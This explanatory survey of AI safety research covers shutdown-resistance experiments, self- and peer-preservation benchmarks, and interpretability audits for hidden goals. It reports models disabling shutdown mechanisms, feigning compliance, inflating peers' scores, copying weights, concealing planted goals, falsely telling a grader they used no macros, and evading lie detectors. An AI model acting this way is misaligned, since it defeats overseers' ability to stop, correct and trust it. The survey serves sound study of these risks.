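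Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but point out that it concerns arbitrary programs. Engineers can start with components proved to have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This gives them a proof for each system they build, so they do not need a checker that works on every program. Many structural engineers work in roughly this way, without a method for assessing every possible structure.

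Melo and colleagues also want the system to halt after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network does this, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and someone could in principle check them all, but in practice there are far too many. An input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of ordinary text, already gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

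Melo and colleagues suggest a filter, a "judge" function that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. Every output then passes the judge's test whatever the network computes, but somebody has to write that test, and nobody has a formula for harm. Agents complicate this because they can call a model in a loop that never ends, even if the model itself always halts, and checking each output separately doesn't show that the whole sequence is acceptable. Melo and colleagues respond by limiting the number of steps. The title of the 2025 version of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, is stronger than their conclusion that halting makes alignment checkable but does not guarantee it.

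Yampolskiy had anticipated this reply and conceded that it is correct in theory, but he argued that safety researchers probably won't build the first general AI. At a large machine learning conference with 10,000 attendees, perhaps 100 go to the safety workshop. If safety researchers are 1 per cent of the field and ten times as productive as everyone else, they have about a 9 per cent chance of building the first such system, which leaves about a 91 per cent chance that it is built without safety in mind. This is a weak guess, because conference attendance is a poor guide to what a large laboratory will do. Still, nobody assembled today's language models from proven parts, so his practical conclusion may be right.

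Another objection concerns systems that modify themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system, at least in principle, but proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next modification of itself. On this view, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate, and such a system is no longer general. The same reply seems available here, since designers could permit only modifications that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this kind of restriction and counts it as a sacrifice of generality. The dispute is therefore partly about how restricted a system can be and still count as the kind that raised the concern.

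The impossibility results rule out a universal guarantee, but they do not show that any particular system will resist shutdown, or how often. Critch calculated that a million operations would require about 99.9999% reliability, which is extremely demanding but short of certainty. The relevant evidence on existing language models comes from experiments.

### Interrupting a task

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. They gave each model a simple task in a computer environment that also contained a shutdown mechanism, and recorded whether the model subverted the mechanism to finish the task. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes did. The rates differed greatly between models, and for some they reached 97 per cent even with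 an explicit instruction not to interfere.

Whether models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown depended on how strong and clear it was and where it appeared. Developers normally put standing rules in the system prompt, a block of text that precedes the user's messages and is supposed to carry more authority. Yet models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction there than in the user's own message. This weakens the case for relying on system prompt rules to control an agent.

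Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) designed the tests in *ShutdownMod* to look more like ordinary work. They cut off recordings of agents doing coding tasks at various points, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. They used 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 real developer sessions from SWE-chat. With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten interruption points per task, this made 63,000 evaluations. Some requests simply told the model to stop. Others gave a reason, such as an emergency elsewhere, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

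An agent that receives an unexpected order to stop has a legitimate question about who sent it. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the agent check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. With this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. A smaller set of trials had no signature check. In another set, the stop request appeared inside a file or query result that the agent read during its work, where it had no authority and the agent should have ignored it. The Terminal-Bench results were:

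| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly stopped for a planted request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

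When Fable 5 had no way to check who sent a command to stop, it failed to stop in nearly a quarter of the trials and ignored almost every planted request, but it stopped every time when it could check a signature. This looks much more like caution about unauthenticated commands than resistance to its operator. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, stopped for nearly everyone. A low rate of "resistance" is therefore not always a good sign, because an agent that anyone can switch off is not under its operator's control either.

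Models rarely announced that they were refusing. In 77 per cent of the failures in trials without a signature check, the model neither stopped nor registered a refusal or a delay. It usually carried on with the task. An operator who watched only for open refusals would have missed most of these failures.

### Decisions about the agent itself and its peers

In *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent has more room to affect the outcome. A simulated human talks with an agent over several turns and lets it decide something about itself, such as whether to shut down, accept monitoring, give up computing power or pass its work to a replacement. One agent, a research assistant, learns that stopping for a security update means permanent deletion. It says it will keep running in the background and never uses its shutdown tool.

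Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios and found self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of episodes. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of the affected episodes, or about 18 per cent of all episodes, the human did not get the outcome they needed. Requests to give up access or computing power produced the most self-preservation, at 69 per cent.

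Their broad definition covers blocking a shutdown, but also arguing against it, delaying it, or handing a delegated decision back to the human. The last is close to what the well-behaved robot does in the off-switch game. More worryingly, in 43 per cent of the self-preservation cases the conversation looked like compliance, but the tool-use log showed that the agent had never taken the step it promised or reported.

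Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate in this benchmark, but in Biyani and colleagues' main trials it failed to stop in at most 1.1 per cent of cases on any of the three datasets. The two results are compatible because the agent in those trials is ordered to stop, while the agent in the benchmark is left to decide and given reasons to decide in its own favour. Neither number should therefore be quoted as the model's rate of shutdown resistance.

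*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested what agents do when another model faces shutdown. They placed seven models in a fictional company and asked each to assess a second model or manage the files containing its weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the second model's shutdown, and nothing in the instructions asked the first model to prevent this. All seven showed what the researchers call "peer preservation", which included inflating the other model's scores, disabling its shutdown mechanism and copying its weights elsewhere.

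Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a history of good cooperation with the peer. Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would shut the peer down, called them unethical, and asked for an appeals process. An open refusal still leaves the operator's instruction undone, but the operator knows about it.

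These rates come from scenarios the researchers designed to produce a conflict, and the highest rates come from particular models in particular conditions. The researchers also ran the weight-copying scenario in two agent programs that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there too. These results matter for using AI to supervise AI, because a supervising model that does not report another model's failures is a poor safeguard, whatever the cause.

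### Why the models resist

The simplest explanation is that models have some drive to preserve themselves, and there is a little evidence for it. When Zhang and colleagues changed the consequence for the agent from deletion to restriction, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the needed outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. This was also the only change that reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate. Other experiments fit the explanation less well. Zhang and colleagues note that in experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, telling models they would never run again raised sabotage only modestly, and only in models that already showed it. A general drive to survive also should not depend heavily on whether a peer is present, but in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of trials when alone and 31 per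 cent when a peer was present.

A drive to finish the task explains the coding experiments better. In Biyani and colleagues' trials, the request that announced the task's cancellation produced the fewest failures on all three datasets, as one would expect if unfinished work is the obstacle. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent late in the recording, and statements that the work was nearly done also became more common. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly. However, these are only the reasons the models gave, and they gave none for about half of the SWE-bench failures. This explanation also fits the peer experiments poorly, because there the model could have finished its task by doing what it was told.

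Ambiguous instructions clearly explain many of the failures. Stronger wording reduced sabotage for most of the models that Schlatter and colleagues tested, and the signature check removed most of the failures for several models in the table above. The two sets of trials also differed in other ways, such as the number of interruption points, so the signature check may not explain the whole reduction. But ambiguity cannot explain every failure. Some models still interfered after an explicit instruction not to, and 60.8 per cent of the failures in the SWE-chat sessions occurred after the agent had received confirmation that the request was genuine. The SWE-chat result needs some caution, because 18.5 per cent of those sessions' failures were responses that agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing.

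The last explanation is the wording of the experimenters' prompts. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of blackmail and similar behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the user's original goal. When they left this language out, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. They added that companies almost never use such language in real prompts.

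This is a good reason not to treat the rates in those early experiments as forecasts for ordinary use. It is also consistent with the low rates in the replayed developer sessions, where four of the seven models never failed to stop. It does not explain the peer experiments, since Dawn Song, who led them, told Kahn that their prompts contained no language of this kind. Song's team does not know why the behaviour occurs, and its suggestions include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data and an overextended idea of harm. It is not very reassuring that the trouble depends on the prompt, because an operator can stress the importance of a goal in a single sentence, and over enough deployments some operators will do so.

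Different explanations are probably right for different experiments. But even if a model resisted shutdown only to finish its task, the result still matters for catastrophic risk. Soares and colleagues argued that resisting shutdown is useful for achieving almost any goal, not that machines would fear death. An agent that disables a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple exercise is a small example of this. The task-completion explanation does change the remedy. If the goal comes from the prompt, the operator can rewrite the prompt to say that shutdown takes priority. If the model acquired the goal in training, the operator may not know the goal is there. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that came from the prompt, and they expect that agents with misaligned goals from training may resist more.

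### Compliance and prevention

If a model stopped in all 63,000 trials, that would be good evidence about how it responds to a stop request during ordinary coding work. It would be much weaker evidence about a system that could keep the request from ever arriving. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant. In terms of the off-switch game, the dangerous choice is whether to wait for the human. Their test begins after the robot has chosen to wait, and records what happens when the human presses the switch.

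A perfect score might be only weak evidence that a model would allow its own shutdown. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model would prevent shutdown if it had the means. A model that would do this has little reason to refuse in a test where refusal achieves nothing and reveals the problem, particularly if it recognises that it is being tested. If it would comply as reliably as a harmless model, the developer should still think the chance is 1 per cent after 63,000 successful trials, or 63 million.

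Experiments that put the shutdown mechanism within the agent's reach are better tests, and Biyani and colleagues recommend combining this design with theirs. Schlatter and colleagues caught a model interfering with the mechanism, which a stop request alone could not have revealed. But a model that leaves a switch alone during a simple task might interfere with it when more is at stake or when it has subtler options. Failing these tests is strong evidence of a problem, but passing them becomes less informative as the system becomes more capable.

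If a system has no real means of preventing shutdown, its compliance with a request to stop is most of what matters, and people can also cut its power or revoke its permissions from outside. That protection lasts only while the means of stopping the system stay out of reach of it and any other models that might help it. The operators also need a reason to stop it. 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case involving an internal research assistant. The assistant had learned from a workplace chat that an update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart, then dropped the idea and warned the researchers instead. Nobody had yet asked it to stop, so a compliance test would not have measured this behaviour.

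## Searching a model for hidden goals

A model with a hidden goal could behave well in every test and still pursue that goal once it has the opportunity. Behavioural tests, including the shutdown experiments, cannot rule this out, so some researchers have looked for hidden goals inside the model. A goal that affects what a model does should also affect its activations. But researchers might not recognise the effect, and it is unclear what they could conclude from failing to find it.

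### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons, the network's individual units, are the natural place to start, but early results were discouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

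A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this packing. It takes an activation *h*, which is a list of numbers, and computes a strength *f* for each of a large number of components called features. Each feature has a fixed direction *d*, itself a list of numbers as long as *h*. Adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths gives an approximation of the original activation:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

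Training makes this approximation as close as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Because only a few features are active at a time, each has a fair chance of representing one recognisable concept. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and labels the feature, for example as "recipes". Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see whether the model behaves differently.

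The labels are guesses from examples, and the approximation always leaves something out, possibly the part that matters. The set of features also depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which AI auditors looked for a goal that researchers had planted using fabricated documents. The auditors could find the goal with an autoencoder trained on those documents, but failed with one trained without them. Someone looking for an unknown goal would not know which documents to include.

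Even a correctly labelled feature shows only that a concept is present. A feature for deception might be active because the model is planning to deceive someone, or because it is summarising a play about deception, such as *Othello*.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary English, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and estimates the original activation. The closer the estimate is to the original, the higher the verbaliser's reward.

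Without preparation the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries that another model has written of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning then improves the pair. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The preparation typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

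To test whether the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, but it probably would not have worked at all if the description were irrelevant.

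NLA outputs also include fabricated claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one output included a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring at several points in a text were more likely to be true. Readers can check these claims against the text, but not the claims about the model's reasoning that an auditor cares about.

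*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the training target. A description is rewarded for containing enough information to identify the activation, and a false description can do that. You can point out a man at a party as "the one drinking a martini" even if his glass contains water. The rhyme experiment partly answers this objection, because editing the words changed the behaviour roughly as their meaning would suggest. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French also did little harm to the reconstruction, so the verbaliser does not seem to use a private code, though a false description would survive translation as well as a true one.

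In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found evidence for both sides. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the period in which a book was written, a writer's native language or a blogger's age group. Under almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. An NLA can therefore bring out knowledge that a model has but cannot report.

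However, better reconstruction did not always mean better descriptions. All the measures improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about historical period and about how the model had solved maths problems. Rewarding true claims in a short final phase substantially reduced false ones. Doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, which also avoids false claims.

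### The auditing game of March 2025

To test whether any of these tools can expose a hidden goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how the company built one from Claude 3.5 Haiku for an auditing game, in which one group plants a goal and others try to find it.

The goal concerned reward models, which are AI systems that imitate human judgement and score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They trained Claude on documents that presented these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It went on to exploit the other five too. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that Claude had been taught that reward models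 score them highly, so it had evidently learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Claude readily admitted this at first, but the researchers then trained it never to give the reason for its behaviour.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams could search a representative sample of the training data, and the fourth had no access to the data. After a period of open-ended investigation, Anthropic told the teams about one of the odd behaviours and asked them to find its cause and any other behaviours with the same cause.

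Of the four teams, only the three with training data found the hidden goal. The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks. They also wrote the opening of a supposedly private note for the model to continue, and the continuation sometimes described deliberately avoiding any mention of reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders. The breakthrough came from finding the small set of documents about reward models' flaws, after which the teams could read the list of flaws or ask the model to describe them in full.

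The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and browsed the features that became active, which led to documents that gave evidence of the model's hidden goal. Anthropic later found the documents equally well by typing the same sentence into a search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, so the team's success is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed.

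Sparse autoencoders did better than searching the training data when the starting point was an example of odd behaviour. Searching for a chocolate omelette recipe only turned up more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' flaws, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to include chocolate. The game as a whole, however, mainly shows that people can find a goal when the training data contains documents explaining it, and there would be no such documents for a goal that emerged by accident.

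### Audits by AI agents

Human teams can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a similar task to an AI agent. The target was again a version of Haiku with the reward-model goal. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target and, depending on the trial, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It won if its report established that the target had learned that its quirks exploited flaws in reward models.

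According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who could not see the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's own training text did not contain the planted documents either, so this was an advance on the earlier game.

The advance was narrower than it looks from the numbers. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located the model's representation of reward-model flaws. The output of NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific quirks but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know which layer to choose. When the auditor in the experiment could search the early training text, which included the planted documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

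A success rate of 12 per cent would be more useful if auditors could simply repeat the investigation. Ten independent attempts would produce at least one correct report with probability

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

But the attempts would not really be independent, because they would share tools and blind spots. The developer would also have to identify the one correct report among ten. The benchmark doesn't measure how often these auditors would accuse a harmless model, because the target always had a hidden goal.

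Testing on a single model may also make a particular tool look better or worse than it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. An AI investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses per attempt.

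| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

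None of the three successful tools in the table uses the model's internals. Tools that do use internals helped with some targets. For example, an SAE raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16, but two of the helper-model tools reached 15 in 16. The honesty adjustment was counterproductive because it often made models produce false confessions of misalignment, and the investigator then pursued false leads.

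Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators often failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, an SAE showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. This should improve somewhat as investigators become more capable, but it is still a reason to judge a tool by what its users discover rather than by the information it displays.

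### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0 per cent. Researchers then altered the model's activations by subtracting a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The perfect score therefore partly reflected the model's improved ability to recognise the tests.

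Developers can read a chain of thought to see whether a model mentions being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by running an NLA on 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response. They counted a response as aware if the description of any one token referred to a test. The results, as Anthropic reports them, were:

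| Setting | Responses with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never stated any suspicion. The NLA measure exceeded 5 per cent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

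Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them away. When they rewrote the prompts to look more like real use, it stayed the same or fell in all eleven evaluations they tried. This is fairly convincing evidence that the NLA detects something connected with evaluation awareness.

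The percentages are much less meaningful than the comparison between them, because they depend on how many tokens are read. If each token had the same independent chance of giving a sign of awareness, a 26 per cent rate over 50 tokens would mean about 0.6 per cent per token, and reading 200 tokens would flag 70 per cent of the responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparisons.

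The NLA measure can also miss obvious cases. In one test, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested. The 50 tokens seldom fell on the relevant passage, and even when a token was next to an open statement of suspicion, its description did not mention the suspicion. A low NLA reading is therefore poor evidence that a model believes a situation is real.

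### Planted goals and natural ones

Researchers planted all the hidden goals in these games, and it is unclear whether success at finding them would carry over to a goal that arose by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers searched for surprising responses to real user prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

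They then asked an AI predictor which edits would change a behaviour. The predictor had the original conversation and, in some trials, access to SAEs, NLAs or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, NLA outputs contained such a link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

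Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with auditing games to how researchers plant behaviours. Brief extra training on one narrow subject leaves that subject in the activations even when the prompt has nothing to do with it. If a model is keeping a word secret, for instance, researchers can search the activations at the start of its answer for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it does not stand out.

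This is a good reason to discount results from auditing games, but only to a degree, because misreading a parameter name is very unlike having a hidden goal. A lasting goal might be active in many unrelated conversations, as the secret word is, which would make it easier to find than the causes of Gemma's mistakes. It might also have formed gradually over the whole of training and be mixed up with everything else the model learned, which could make it harder to find. Nobody has a confirmed example of a hidden goal that arose naturally, so these possibilities can't yet be checked.

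In other ways planted goals may be harder to find, because researchers deliberately train these models not to confess. How they are trained makes a large difference. In *AuditBench*, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts, averaged over tools, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then learned to hide it by imitating discreet answers. The rate was 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and were then penalised for confessing. On models with this stronger training against confession, internal tools on average made the investigator slightly worse. A goal that arose by accident might come with no training in concealment, so asking the model could reveal it. The worrying case is a model capable enough to work out for itself that it should conceal the goal.

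### The dispute over what reading models can achieve

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that learning to interpret models is urgent because they may become enormously powerful before anyone understands how they work. In 2025 he compared the aim to a brain scan that would reveal tendencies such as deception and power-seeking, and set a target of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. The audits in May 2026 were still far from this, with a success rate of 12 to 15 per cent on a planted goal.

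In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, disputed most of the proposed ways in which interpretability would reduce risk. One of his objections was that a model could be deceptive without having a distinct deceptive part for an auditor to find. Each step of its reasoning might be harmless, but the model might still deceive its operator because of how that reasoning interacts with its situation. Segerie also argued that other kinds of safety work could often achieve the same aims more directly.

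NLAs partly answer the first objection, because researchers can apply them at the moment a model acts. In one training task, researchers told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. Nothing in its visible reasoning explained the line, but the NLA described it as a trick to mislead a grader. An auditor did not need to find a permanent "deception" component in advance, but someone did have to know where to look. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens about every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

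Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues examined four such cases and found that a language model could guess the cause of each from a description of the behaviour alone. This finding is closer to Segerie's second objection. It weakens the claim that the tool was necessary, but it does not show that anyone would have picked out the right guess in practice.

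Segerie later became more optimistic about interpretability's feasibility, partly because of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but still thought the field should give priority to other work. Around the same time, researchers at Google DeepMind were becoming less optimistic about SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 working on them and had expected detectors built from SAE features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary detectors, but this turned out to be mostly false. They concluded that SAEs are useful for discovering unexpected things in a model but usually not the best tool when researchers already know what they are looking for.

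Neel Nanda, who leads that team, argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will reliably find deceptive AI. Every method has errors, and nobody can show that a model contains nothing they failed to recognise. Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth having as one of several layers of defence. How much another layer helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose that reading the chain of thought misses half of all deceptive models and a tool that examines the model's internals misses 80 per cent. Together they miss 40 per cent if their failures are independent, but still miss half if the tool catches only models that the chain of thought also exposes.

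The evidence on evaluation awareness suggests that internal monitoring and chain-of-thought monitoring fail in different cases. NLAs found signs of awareness that were absent from the model's output, and missed awareness that was explicit in it. Chain-of-thought monitoring may also be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Both findings make Nanda's argument for an internal layer stronger than it was in 2025, but they don't make that layer more reliable.

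In late 2025 Nanda's team gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as their main aim. They now choose practical tasks on current models where success should indicate progress towards a real safety goal, and try the simplest methods first. When Gemini interfered with a shutdown script, for instance, they read its chain of thought and concluded that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, and the model then always complied in that setting, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

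Critics say this approach gives up on understanding. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and a field where every project must have a practical use may never make discoveries like theirs. Critics also complain that much of AI safety research no longer tries to solve misalignment. Defenders of the new approach reply that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can add up to a large reduction in risk. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should pursue open-ended science, but thinks the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it.

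Much of this disagreement depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If developers get many chances to notice a misaligned model before it can do serious damage, a tool that catches a fifth of cases each time is valuable. If the first dangerous model is also good at hiding, and one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, such a tool helps very little. The case for trying to understand models properly is then much stronger, even though the attempt is unlikely to succeed.

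### Neurons reconsidered

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that models are easier to understand than the field had assumed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, contends that the confusion over neurons in the early image model came mostly from problems with the network's design and from weak tools, not from superposition. Ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret, with no change in its size or training data. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are treated separately. The essay presents these ideas as a working hypothesis.

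Shone and Dunlap (2026), publishing with Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases it contributes the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

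Even if each neuron in a model makes sense, there may be too many for anyone to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that only a small share of neurons matters at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated one of its measurements on 23 models. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

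Knowing what every neuron contributes would not immediately reveal a model's goals, just as understanding each line of a program does not immediately reveal its bugs. But in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been given extra training. Their method compares each neuron with its counterpart in the model before that training. If a goal formed during the main training run, there may be no version of the model without it to use for comparison.

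Despite these findings, Anthropic's interpretability team has not returned to its long-term plan of decomposing models completely. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had moved away from that plan towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not express and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, including in real incidents, while still doing some basic science. Both companies now hold roughly the position that Nanda's critics dislike. Anthropic says its main reason is that it needs the tools now.

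### Training against a detector

Developers who have a detector for deception will be tempted to train the model until the detector stops flagging it. The model can reach that point by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way the detector misses, and *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports both outcomes. The paper's lie detector responded largely to whether a statement was true, but it also relied partly on superficial cues, and the researchers could write an example by hand that fooled it. A training process that tries huge numbers of answers can presumably find more such examples.

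A simple calculation shows what this does to the evidence. Suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being deceptive, and that a detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of deceptive models and 5 per cent of honest ones. If the detector stays silent, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2 per cent. Now suppose that training has taught deceptive models to evade the detector, so that it raises an alarm for only 5 per cent of them as well. After the same silence, the chance of deception is still 10 per cent. If training had made the model honest instead, the risk really would have fallen, but the detector's reading would be the same. The developer needs some other evidence to tell the two apart.

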